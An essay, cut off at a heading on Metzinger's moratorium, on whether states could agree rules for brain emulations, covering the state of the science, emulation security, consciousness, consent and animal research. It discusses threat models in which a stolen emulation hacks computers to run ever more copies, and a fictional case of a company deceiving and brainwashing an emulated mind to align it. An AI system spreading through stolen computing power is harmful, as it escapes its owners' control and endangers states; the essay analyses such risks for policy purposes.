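# International agreements on brain emulation: security, research ethics, rights and enforcement

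## What brain emulation is and what an agreement on it would have to do

A brain emulation is a software model of a particular brain that reproduces its internal causal workings closely enough to behave as that brain does. Researchers call a model of the entire brain a whole brain emulation. Nobody has built one of a human or a mouse, and attempts on the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, have so far fallen short. The idea still matters to lawyers and diplomats because a faithful model of a human brain might remember, think and suffer as the person did, and it would also be a computer file that someone could copy, edit, sell or delete.

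States may one day want common rules for brain emulations. Whether they could agree on rules and keep to them depends partly on who can build an emulation and how an outsider would recognise one.

### How a brain would be emulated

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out a technical roadmap for whole brain emulation in 2008, when the idea was still largely theoretical. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, reviews the seventeen years since and divides the work into three steps.

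The first is to record the brain at work in a living animal. Electrodes pick up the firing of single neurons precisely, but only from hundreds or a few thousand cells at a time. Calcium imaging covers far more cells. Researchers alter the animal's genes so that its neurons glow when active, then film the glow through a microscope. The film is too slow to catch single impulses in many cells. Researchers can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light and watch what changes elsewhere, which helps them tell cause from coincidence.

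The next step is to map the wiring, which can only be done once the animal is dead. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. As Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), a connectome gives the number of synapses (contact points) between two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or the cells' electrical properties.

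In the third step, researchers write equations for the neurons and their connections, use the recordings to fill in what the map lacks, and run the model. They often use the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, a unit that adds up incoming signals as charge, gradually loses that charge, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. More detailed models divide each cell into compartments and track its ion channels. Researchers may also give the model a simulated body, so that its output moves limbs and the movement changes its sensory input.

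Many computer models imitate brains without being emulations. Zanichelli and colleagues adopt a distinction from the 2008 roadmap between a simulation, which matches the original's outputs by any means, and an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. Their example is a language model, a program that learns the statistical patterns of text, trained on one person's diary. It might write convincingly in the diarist's style. But if someone asked it about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, its answer would probably be made up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

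The definition requires the causes to match "at a chosen level of biophysical detail", but nobody yet knows which level is sufficient. Modelling neurons and synapses may be enough, or the model may also have to include individual molecules and the glial cells that surround neurons. The drafters of a treaty would have to choose a level without a settled scientific answer.

### Where the science stands

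Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 percent of the animal's neurons. No experiment has yet recorded that share of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing individual cells. The table gives their findings as of September 2025 for the five organisms they studied.

| Organism | Neurons | Recording of activity | Wiring map | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
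| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | About half the neurons at once | Complete, for several individuals | 136 neurons driving a body that crawls in zigzags |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Over 70,000 neurons, about once a second | Whole brain imaged; correction of the tracing under way | Single circuits, such as the one that holds the fish steady in a current |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | Nearly the whole volume, but not every cell separately | Complete | Whole-brain model, tested on feeding and grooming |
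| Mouse | about 70 million | Up to a million neurons near the surface, twice a second | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | Patches of visual cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | Tiny volumes, in patients | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Very large runs with simplified neurons, as tests of hardware |

The worm shows how far a wiring map is from an emulation. Its connectome dates from 1986. In a later experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers activated neurons in the worm's head and measured the signals between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses. As many as forty to fifty percent of the synaptic connections can also vary between two worms of the same age. The 1986 map combined several worms, so a model that relies on it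 doesn't exactly represent any individual worm.

Recording is harder in larger brains. Tissue scatters light, so microscopes can resolve single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues foresee only speculative technologies that could record all of a mouse's neurons together at useful speed. Emulating a mouse, let alone a person, will therefore require inferring how cells behave from their structure, a problem nobody has solved. Some laboratories are looking for easier animals. The Janelia Research Campus near Washington is shifting towards *Danionella*, a tiny transparent fish, to watch an entire brain work in real time, NPR reported in *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026).

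Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. According to the short summary that accompanies their report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, and one such project would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The summary places a human emulation effort at least about a decade away, with a budget above ten billion dollars and a coalition on the scale of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Zanichelli and colleagues want to draw talent into the field, so these dates may be optimistic. But the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. If emulations arrive in the order the summary suggests, an agreement negotiated today would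 apply to emulations of insects and small fish long before it applied to a human one.

### The Eon Systems fly

The best-known claim to have gone further came in March 2026 from Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco. It released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. The Decoder, in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes the fly more modestly, as a first step built mostly from parts that other groups had published.

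The brain is a model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. Eon gives its size as approximately 140,000 neurons; Zanichelli and colleagues, describing the same model, put it at just over 127,400. All the neurons are of the leaky integrate-and-fire type and share the same parameters. The strength of a connection follows a very simple rule:

strength = *W* × *s* × *n*

Here *n* is the number of synapses from one neuron to the next, and *s* is +1 if the sending neuron excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them. *W* is a single constant for the whole brain. Shiu's team set it so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 impulses a second drove a feeding motor neuron to about 80 percent of its maximum firing rate. The model had no body and no other fitted values, but 91 percent of its 164 experimental predictions were correct.

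Eon joined this model to NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body with 87 joints. The two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world activate the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model computes a response. To steer the body, the program then reads a handful of the descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body and number more than a thousand in a real fly. Separate controllers that had learned to imitate walking flies produce the leg movements, and the team chose by hand how strongly each descending neuron would act on the body. Signals from the simulated eyes reach the brain model but barely affect what the fly does, and Eon calls them "decorative". The model largely lacks learning, hormonal change and internal states such as hunger, so it has no good way to reproduce the difference between how a fed fly and a starved one react to sugar.

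Two weeks after the announcement, *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) showed that realistic walking is little evidence that a simulation has copied a fly's brain. The University of Washington group attached a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body. They connected the body's 148 sensors at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor activity into leg movements. The chimera walked very realistically, though worms have no legs and the arrangement makes no biological sense. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that any random network might produce a walking fly if connected to the body in Eon's way. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report, conceded in the same article that Eon's result is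 "not a full blown copy of a fly".

Some of the dispute is hard for outsiders to settle. The Transmitter reported that Eon connected the parts using deep reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, but Eon describes controllers trained by imitation and links set by hand. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* for the journal eLife pointed out that Eon had published no paper or code with its claim. The reviewer also criticised the sphinx experiment for lacking an obvious control, a run with a shuffled or random network in place of the worm's.

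The sphinx undermines the inference from lifelike movement to a faithful brain, but it does not refute the brain model inside Eon's fly. The evidence for that model is the 164 predictions that Shiu's team compared with real flies, including some with particular neurons silenced or activated. Mineault took a similar view of the hobby projects that followed the September 2026 release of a male fly's connectome, concluding that nobody has uploaded a fly. Behaviour alone cannot show whether a program is an emulation, so an inspector under an agreement would have to examine the inside of the model and compare it with data from the original brain.

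### What an agreement could cover

An agreement on brain emulation could cover at least three subjects, together or separately. Emulation security means protecting an emulation's data, hardware and running state against copying, alteration, deletion or seizure. Research ethics covers questions such as whether a laboratory may run a copy in pain or delete it when the experiment ends. Rights would go furthest, since they would give the emulation its own claims against its maker and the state.

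Rights and much of research ethics depend on moral status. A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake, and people who doubt that software could be conscious will mostly deny that emulations have it. Security rules don't require settling whether emulations have moral status, because a government that regards an emulation as property still has good reason to stop others from stealing it.

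An agreement could be a treaty or soft law. A treaty is binding under international law on the states that consent to it. Soft law consists of declarations, recommendations and guidelines that states adopt without taking on a legal duty, so governments usually find it easier to accept. Either form could contain a moratorium, an agreed halt to a kind of research for a set time or until certain conditions hold. No treaty specific to brain emulation appears to exist.

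### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting little from a future agreement rests on four premises.

1. States disagree on what deserves protection.
2. A state that defects, meaning that it breaks the agreement openly or in secret while others keep it, may gain a great deal.
3. Defection can be hidden.
4. Rules change little without verification, the means by which the parties find out whether the others comply, and enforcement, the means by which they stop a breach or make it costly.

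If all four are true, states will either fail to agree or produce symbolic law, which expresses a value but has little effect on conduct because nobody enforces it or is able to.

The first premise is about reaching an agreement and the rest are about keeping one. They also depend on each other. A large gain from cheating does little harm if cheats expect to be caught and punished, and secrecy matters mainly when someone could gain by cheating.

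Each premise may also hold in some areas and not in others. Disagreement over moral status is a serious obstacle to an agreement on rights but a much smaller obstacle to one on security. How easily the work can be hidden depends on its stage. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that imaging a whole mouse brain within five years would take 40 to 50 advanced electron microscopes running in parallel, and a facility of that size would be hard to overlook. Once built, a model of an entire insect nervous system runs on a single graphics processor, which is much easier to hide.

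## Emulation security: protecting emulated minds and protecting others from them

States seem more likely to agree on security than on research ethics or rights, but "security" covers two aims. One is emulation security, which protects emulations from people who would misuse them. The other is to protect people and states from what emulations make possible, such as a workforce or an army that its owner can enlarge by copying a file. The theft of a single emulation can defeat both aims, because the thief can abuse it and also copy it. The aims can also conflict. If only the emulation can open the machine it runs on, it is safe from an abusive owner, but the police can't inspect the machine either.

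### What people could do to an emulation

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) explains that an emulation lacks the protection of a human body, which nobody can copy and which holds a person's memories together with the organs that keep the person alive. Anyone with access to the computer can erase or change the emulation's software and data. The emulation also needs hardware that it may not control, and someone could copy it without its ever finding out. Chomanski (2022), who quotes Sandberg's passage in *Sims and Vulnerability*, compares this dependence to a small child's, except that it may last for the emulation's whole existence and the emulation may have an adult's mind.

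Copying is the hardest of these harms to detect, because the original stays where it was. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleague Carl Shulman (2023) hold that software piracy "can be tantamount to kidnapping and human trafficking". Trafficking is the closer comparison, since the thief leaves the victim in place and creates a second one to put to work. The claim rests on another of their propositions, that a sufficiently faithful human emulation would be conscious. Philosophers dispute this. Eric Mandelbaum, whose objections Chomanski summarises, has raised the possibility that consciousness requires the brain's biological hardware. Someone who takes that view could still regard the theft as a grave breach of privacy, because the file would contain a person's memories.

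A stolen copy can also be used to attack other copies of the same mind. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an experimenter could test manipulations on exact copies until one worked, then use it on all the others.

An attacker could alter even an emulation's goals and what it finds rewarding. The victim might not complain afterwards, because the same edit could remove the wish to complain. As a safeguard, Bostrom and Shulman suggest keeping an earlier saved state of the mind and letting it approve or veto later changes once it has seen their effects. This works only if the attacker can't also reach the saved state.

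Saved states are also the usual remedy for deletion. Malware could erase an emulation and leave the machine working for the attacker to use, but the emulation could resume from a backup stored elsewhere. Backups are the best protection against deletion, but they make copying easier because each one is another file that someone could steal.

Whoever holds a copy can also force it to run. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, mention the worry that a person's mind might run on a system controlled by someone who doesn't care about that person's interests. They surveyed 22 practitioners of biostasis, which means preserving people in the hope that later technology can revive them. On average, the practitioners gave a 62 percent probability that emulation will one day make it technically possible to revive people preserved in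 2025 or earlier. Practitioners are more hopeful than most scientists, as McKenzie and colleagues admit. But if they are even partly right, some future emulations would be made from people already in storage, whose guardians would have to keep them safe for decades. Forced running is worse at high speed. If subjective time rises with the speed of computation, as Bostrom and Shulman believe, an emulation run at a hundred times normal speed would live through a year in less than four days.

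An emulation can also lose its hardware through a power cut, a creditor's seizure or a war. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* discusses a scenario from economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which emulations live in a few giant cities. A few large bombs could destroy the whole population. Backups in distant places would reduce that danger, but there would be more places to guard.

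### Ownership, encryption and tamper-resistant machines

Sandberg proposed that emulations should have strict privacy protection and either own the hardware they run on or have legal protection for it, because the hardware is in a sense their body. He added that encrypted simulation and tamper-resistant special-purpose machines might help. Chomanski, who reports the proposal, objects that it still needs trustworthy people to enforce it.

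Owning the machine it runs on would give an emulation some protection when a company fails or a contract ends, because a creditor could repossess a rented server but not the emulation's own machine. Courts would first have to accept that an emulation can own things, which is already a large step towards rights. Ownership would also do little to prevent copying, since someone could copy the emulation without taking the machine.

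Encryption deals with copying more directly, but ordinary encryption protects a scan only in storage. The computer has to decrypt the data to run the emulation, and an intruder can read them then. Homomorphic encryption would prevent this by calculating with data that remain encrypted. For example, someone could encrypt the numbers 4 and 5, have an untrusted computer add them, and decrypt the answer, 9, without revealing any of the three numbers to it.

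That example comes from a programmer quoted in *Pre-Investigation into Security Requirements for Future Brain Emulations* (2021), published in the newsletter Dragonsphere Report, whose writer claims no expertise. The programmer had built a prototype of an encrypted neural network for the US Department of Defense, and warned that the method either restricts the mathematics one can do or runs extremely slowly. Steps at which a unit switches on or off were especially difficult. The simple neurons in today's fly model have such a step, since each fires when its charge crosses a threshold, and a brain model repeats that test for every neuron many times a second. Faster methods may arrive long before a human emulation does, but encrypted simulation may still require a lot of computing.

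Tamper-resistant hardware could tie an emulation to one machine. The Dragonsphere Report mentions the physically unclonable function, a circuit whose tiny manufacturing irregularities act as a fingerprint nobody can reproduce. Data locked to that fingerprint would be useless on any other computer, and would be lost if the original computer were destroyed, unless the owner had locked a second copy to a second machine.

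The late Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, doubted that present hardware could support such promises. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015), he argued that engineers will have to rebuild it from the ground up to make a tamper-resistant machine for emulations. Processors leak information through side channels, so an attacker can learn about a secret by measuring how long a calculation takes, how much power it uses or what radio signals the device emits. Computers also contain many smaller computers with designs from the 1980s and 1990s, which nobody has rigorously re-engineered to resist modern attacks. Eckersley noted that developers racing to be first have little incentive to do this work.

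### Why stolen computing time could threaten states

The danger to others depends on how many emulations someone can run and how suddenly that number can grow. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) connect this to whether a computer's owner can keep control of its CPU cycles, the basic steps of work its processor performs.

Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation is comparatively safe if computer owners can enforce their property rights in CPU cycles, and more likely to destabilise relations between states if they cannot. When owners can enforce these rights, a company or state that wants a thousand more emulations must buy or rent the computers to run them. This takes money and time, and rivals may notice and respond. If processor time is easy to steal, a group with one working emulation could break into other people's computers and run copies there for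 almost nothing. If the person it had emulated was a skilled programmer, the copies could look for more computers to break into. Growth would then depend on skill at theft, and a small state or a criminal gang might overtake a much richer power. Governments that feared this would have a reason to strike first.

Large numbers of copies would strain institutions even without a war. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a country must either regulate their creation or modify the rule of one person, one vote. Minds made willing to sacrifice themselves would also weaken criminal law, which relies on people fearing punishment.

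Eckersley and Sandberg also argue that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its impact more gradual. If the first human emulation needs an entire supercomputer, the world can run only a few. If it arrives after computing has become a thousand times cheaper, the same budget would pay for a thousand emulations immediately. Developing emulation early gives governments time to write rules while emulations are still rare.

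They also suggest, less strongly, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the population of emulations would then be larger from the beginning. They regard this prediction as more dependent on the scenario. Scanning early also makes emulation security harder, because scans could accumulate for years before anyone runs them, and thieves could steal them in the meantime.

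The advice to hurry is less sound now than it was in 2014. Computing power has grown enormously since then, while a human emulation is still at least about a decade away by the estimate quoted earlier, so the slow start may no longer be possible. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a recent online essay, also argues that emulations are unlikely ever to match purpose-built AI at cognitive work. If that is right, someone who stole a data centre would do better to run AI on it, and emulations would add little to a danger that states face anyway. The emulations themselves would be no less at risk, because someone might still copy a mind for its secrets or out of cruelty.

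### Attackers and defenders

Eckersley and Sandberg pointed to some arguments that owners can keep computers secure enough for emulations. Eckersley's remarks a year later are compatible with this if computers that secure are possible but nobody has built one yet. Until someone does, attackers and defenders will compete on the computers people already use.

AI tools can reduce the resources needed to attack those machines. An attacker could use an open model, or buy access to a commercial one from someone with no right to sell it. Such a resale would be a small version of what Eckersley and Sandberg feared, because the buyer would be using computing capacity without any right to it.

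AI can also search software for flaws, which helps whichever side acts first. Defenders benefit from finding a flaw if they repair it in time, and attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws. But to repair a flaw, the software's maintainers must write a fix, and every owner must then install it.

Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that companies such as Google and Microsoft had made their systems safer with fuzzers, which feed a program artificial inputs to expose its weaknesses, but that most institutions' tools lagged far behind. He also described mobile phone chips with well-documented bugs that let an attacker take over the phone remotely.

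A thief who wants processor time needs many computers and can use anyone's, so the poorly defended majority matters most. Stealing a scan requires only one careless holder. For both kinds of theft, computers of the kind Eckersley described are closer to the insecure case than to the secure one. This could change if defenders learn to repair flaws as fast as AI finds them.

### Open or closed research

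Whether researchers should publish their work also depends on how secure computers are. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness makes emulation safer if computers are secure, because several groups can keep pace with one another, so that none gains a sudden lead, and outsiders can check the code for mistakes. If insecurity is deep and unavoidable, they think openness may be more dangerous, because published software would show a thief with a scan and stolen processor time how to run an emulation. They tentatively recommended open science and open-source code, but by their own reasoning that recommendation is weaker while most computers remain easy to break into.

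Another drawback of shared code is that one flaw exposes every emulation running on the same open software. In his conversation with Open Philanthropy, Eckersley described the trade-off without settling it: a single well-funded system can be very hard to break into, but a successful break-in compromises every copy. Bostrom and Shulman likewise expect that much of the damage from cyberattacks on digital minds could come from rare, very large events that exploit a flaw shared by many systems.

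A newer objection applies to both open and closed research. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default*, a recent essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a complete human emulation would be very helpful but argues that the research leading up to it would be harmful. Researchers who had solved anywhere from 5 to 95 percent of the problem would have partial emulations, such as an accurate model of how a neuron changes as it learns, and AI developers would use these to build more powerful and more dangerous systems. Secrecy wouldn't help much, the essay says, because so large a project could hardly avoid leaks, staff would move to other employers, and knowing that something works would encourage imitators. The essay points to Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where a neuroscientist has spoken of looking for the brain's "core algorithm".

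*A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* makes no strong claim that AI has borrowed much from brain research so far, and its author admits to being no expert in neuroscience. The essay's explanation is that brain research hasn't yet got far enough to be worth borrowing from, which is plausible but hard to test. One reader of the version on the forum LessWrong replied that they mostly agreed but made an exception for connectomics, and counted some projects to map whole brains among the most valuable work there is. The essay itself allows that connectomics may be an exception. Its argument supports a moratorium on certain kinds of modelling better than it supports any particular security rule.

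For a security agreement, what researchers publish matters more than whether they publish. Fly researchers release both their brain maps and their models, which let Eon build its simulated fly mostly from published parts. But a complete human scan would contain one person's mind, unlike a method for running emulations, which is general scientific knowledge. States could allow open publication of methods, at least while no human scan exists, and still require laboratories to guard scans as they would dangerous pathogens.

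### A stolen scan and a country without rules

No state could provide this protection alone. In a conventional war, an invader who kills a population also destroys the production that made the country worth conquering. Bostrom and Shulman observe that an attacker who hacks or replaces a population of digital minds can leave the hardware intact and take over its output. This makes attacking more attractive. The victim may also be unable to identify the attacker and punish them. Even without a conquest, a state whose wealth lay mainly in the skills of its emulations might lose much of it through one act of piracy, because the thief could sell the same skills for less.

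All this assumes an economy that depends on digital minds, which may never exist. A leaked scan could do harm much earlier. Observer Research Foundation's *Digitising Consciousness and Cognitive Sovereignty* (2026), a policy essay from an Indian think tank, compares brain data to encrypted messages that spies collect today in the hope of reading them later. Someone could record signals from a brain-computer interface now and reconstruct more from them as methods improve. The essay overstates the science by treating Eon's fly as a successful upload, and present interfaces record far too few neurons to recreate anyone. The warning applies better to preserved brains and future scans. The essay also predicts particular trouble in countries whose governments adopt the technology without rules to protect such data.

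Imagine a retired surgeon in country A agrees to a scan. The law in A permits one emulation of her, which must run at normal speed on hardware it owns and may stop whenever it likes. A research institute in country B keeps the backup, with weaker security. An intruder copies the backup and sells it to a company in country C, which has no rules on emulation.

Nothing is missing, so nobody in A or B notices. The company starts 1,000 copies and runs them at ten times normal speed for a year. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of a mind contain twice as much experience as one, and that a mind run faster experiences more subjective time per hour. By that reckoning, the company has produced 10,000 years of experience (1,000 copies × 10 × 1 year), and the surgeon consented to none of it.

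When the copying becomes public, the government of A can look for the intruder and complain to B about the institute. It can also ask C to act against the company, but the company has broken no law there. The emulation's ownership of its machine in A doesn't protect the copies, which run on other machines. Encryption would have helped only if the intruder had failed to get the key. Even if C closes the company, someone could start again from a single surviving file, and no one can prove that every file is gone.

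The more places hold the scan, the worse the odds become. If *n* holders each have an independent chance *p* of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each of twenty holders has a one percent chance per year, the combined chance is about 18 percent a year, or 87 percent over ten years. If one of the twenty is replaced by a careless holder with a 30 percent chance, the yearly figure rises to about 42 percent. These invented numbers show how little A gains by making its own laboratories safer if B does nothing.

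A security agreement would therefore have to cover stored scans as well as running emulations, and include countries that have never scanned anyone. C has the least reason to join because it profits from the copies, none of its own citizens has lost anything, and its government may regard the surgeon's thousand copies as ordinary software.

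## What states would have to agree on in research ethics and rights

A government could in good faith regard the surgeon's thousand copies as ordinary software, because philosophers disagree about whether a program could feel anything and no experiment has settled the question.

### Whether an emulation would be conscious

The case that brain emulations would be conscious rests on functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in the mind. A belief, for example, is a state that results from perception, serves as a premise in reasoning, and combines with desires to produce action. This definition doesn't require cells, so a silicon system whose parts played the same roles would have beliefs too. If the same is true of pain, a faithful emulation of someone in pain would also be in pain.

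David Chalmers, a philosopher whose work Bostrom and Shulman cite, supports this with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. If the resulting brain felt nothing, consciousness must have either vanished when a single neuron was replaced or faded gradually while the person kept insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe.

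*Everything and More* (Mandelbaum, 2022) shows how much one's view of whether an emulation would be conscious depends on one's theory of consciousness. The higher-order thought theory holds that a mental state becomes conscious when the mind has a thought about it. Global workspace theory holds that it becomes conscious when many other processes, such as reasoning and speech, can use it. Both theories define consciousness by what a mental state does, which a computer could reproduce. The biological theory, which the philosopher Ned Block defends, ties consciousness to the brain's own machinery, which converts signals back and forth between electrical and chemical form. An emulation would lack that machinery even if it copied the brain's behaviour exactly.

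Block draws partly on an experiment in which people glance at twelve letters in three rows of four. Without a cue, they can name only three or four of the letters. If a cue points to one row after the letters disappear, they can name three or four letters from that row, whichever row it is. Block infers that people consciously see more than they can report, which is a problem for any theory that equates consciousness with availability to the rest of the mind. Other philosophers interpret the result differently.

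Mandelbaum also argues that a wiring map leaves out too much. Serotonin, dopamine and similar chemicals change how neurons behave, and in the worm they act on every neuron and synapse. This objection is weaker against a full emulation, because engineers could add the chemistry to the model, although they would need far more data. The objection from the biological theory would remain however detailed the model became. Mandelbaum claims only that this theory is one of the few serious ones available, not that it is true.

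Mandelbaum adds that a model without feelings might have no desires, and so might do nothing useful. Robin Hanson, the author of *The Age of Em*, replied in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that employers have never needed to know whether a worker's motivation is real. A reader who had studied under Mandelbaum objected that Mandelbaum meant a copy of only the brain's wiring, which would behave differently from the original. But if Hanson is right about faithful emulations, a government could get all the work it wants from them without deciding whether they suffer.

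Sandberg proposes what he calls a principle of analogy for acting without knowing whether emulations can suffer. As BioEdge quotes it, people should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he explained that it is better to be safe than sorry because there will probably be no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy way to prove it. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't remove the disagreement between states, because a government that thinks the risk of suffering is tiny will accept less expense and delay to avoid it than one that thinks the risk is high.

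### Consent, failed copies and deletion

The most likely way of scanning a human brain for emulation would destroy it. Sandberg told Live Science that the procedure would amount to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. Some countries allow doctors to help a patient die and others imprison them for it, so the scan could be a legal medical service in one country and a serious crime in another.

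Waiting until the volunteer has died avoids that problem, but the emulation may not be the same person as the volunteer who consented. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, points out that this is true even if the emulation is conscious, because nobody understands personal identity well enough to say. He compares identity to fatherhood. Before anyone knew about genes, a society could reasonably hold that a man was a child's father if he acted as one and everyone accepted him. The discovery of DNA added a fact that many courts and families now care about, and a future theory of consciousness might add a similar fact about identity. A treaty that let the original's consent bind the emulation would assume that the two are the same person, which science could later show to be wrong.

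Nobody can ask an emulation for its own consent until it is running. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a digital mind capable of informed consent shouldn't work without giving it, but they don't consider consent sufficient. A company could edit a mind until it agreed, or find one unusually compliant volunteer and make a million copies, all of whom would agree. Both practices would pass an inspection that checked only for consent.

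The first human emulations will probably have defects. Sandberg expects flawed scans to produce brain-damaged emulations that researchers have a duty to care for and perhaps no right to switch off. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes one way this could happen. When people checked a reconstruction of a fly larva's brain by hand, they found signs that it had missed some synapses. If synapses store memories, the same mistake in a human scan would erase or distort some of the person's memories. Longer computer runs would catch more errors, but with diminishing returns, so a laboratory would have to decide how much to spend on preventing memory loss.

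A badly damaged emulation might be unable to say what it wants. In a 2013 talk reported in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg asked when researchers should terminate an emulation whose life wasn't worth living, and whether they might store it indefinitely instead.

Storage may be a humane compromise, depending on what makes death bad. Sandberg argues that death is bad because it may involve suffering and because it permanently ends a person's experience and identity. For an emulation, these harms need not occur together. Suppose a laboratory saves an emulation on Monday, runs it until Friday, deletes it, and restarts it from Monday's file. Sandberg regards this sort of loss as a partial death that may not be as bad as ordinary death. One country could treat it as five days of amnesia and another as the killing of whoever existed on Friday,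 and each could cite a respectable theory of identity.

Sandberg leaves open whether a human emulation may volunteer for a painful or lethal experiment if a backup will replace it afterwards. Current views on self-experimentation rule this out, because they treat some acts as unacceptable in science even if the subject consents. But he notes that opinions about acceptable risk have changed before.

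### Experiments on emulated animals

States will face these questions about animals first, since emulations of insects and small fish are likely to come long before a human one. Virtual animals might eventually replace real ones in laboratories, which is a good reason to allow the work. But researchers would first have to experiment on many real animals to make the virtual ones accurate.

Sandberg's principle implies that if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, it is also cruel to pinch an emulated mouse's simulated tail. He suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving pain systems out of the model. These measures would work for many experiments but not for research on pain, and leaving out the pain system would make the emulation less faithful.

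The principle of analogy would also extend states' existing disagreements about how to treat real animals to emulations. The European Union's directive on laboratory animals covers vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses. The US Animal Welfare Act leaves out mice, rats and birds bred for research. If each government treated an emulation exactly as it treats the original, an emulated mouse would have legal protection in France but none under the American act, and an emulated fly would have none under either law. Emulation is most advanced in flies, and people have already made games in which a simulated fly is tormented. People writing rules on brain organoids, which are small pieces of human brain tissue grown in a dish, face a similar uncertainty about what can suffer.

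### The case of Emma

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) combines most of these problems in one fictional story. In 2080, a company called OpenMind builds Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma begins as an average of their brains and barely functions. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, her thinking resembles dreaming or psychosis, and it takes about a million more years to become coherent. OpenMind must then ensure that her goals are compatible with human interests, which AI researchers call alignment.

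OpenMind places Emma in virtual worlds and lets her believe she has escaped. When she makes a bad choice, the company erases her memory, adjusts her and tries again. It makes her anxious or afraid whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. Emma does office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday, so OpenMind often puts her in that state. It finally sells copies of her, with special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

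Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in this treatment. OpenMind creates Emma for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her and makes her suffer. It deceives her, brainwashes her and watches her constantly. It also confines her, limits her abilities, exploits her labour and denies her any political voice. The company would have to avoid or justify all ten and show that it had committed no others. That could be difficult, because a mind so unlike a human one might suffer in ways that people can't imagine.

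A remedy for one wrong can make another worse. Backups reduce the destruction, but they increase the number of minds that OpenMind has created for its own ends. Disabling Emma's pain centre would probably harm her ability to function. An officer inside the company could defend her interests, but would have no power over the governments whose laws she lives under. Copies sold in a country that represents her fairly might end up being used in one that doesn't.

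OpenMind couldn't make up for the harm by giving Emma pleasure, either. Bradley and Saad quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's point that having once supported a colleague's pay rise wouldn't justify punching her in the nose. The company might also argue that a less ethical rival would otherwise get there first. Bradley and Saad reply that if every company reasoned this way, together they would create the race they feared.

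These concerns apply even if it is uncertain whether Emma is conscious. Bradley and Saad think it is reasonable to give at least a 50 percent probability to her being conscious and having moral interests, and unreasonable on present evidence to give less than 1 percent to her having interests comparable to a human's. Her copies live through about 10 billion years of subjective time in the last round of tests, so even a 1 percent probability implies an expected 100 million years of conscious life. A government that relied on the biological theory to dismiss the problem would therefore need to be more than 99 percent sure of the theory, and Mandelbaum defends it with far less confidence than that.

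Emma is a special case in that much of her suffering comes from making a coherent, obedient mind out of an average of thousands of people. A faithful emulation of one willing adult would start with that adult's memories and values, and wouldn't need millions of years of correction. Bradley and Saad say they aren't predicting how a typical emulation will fare. But any emulation could be confined, left unpaid for its work, deleted or denied a vote.

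If a treaty used the usual definition of an emulation as a model of a particular brain, a company could avoid the treaty by building a model that averages two brains.

### Metzinger's moratorium

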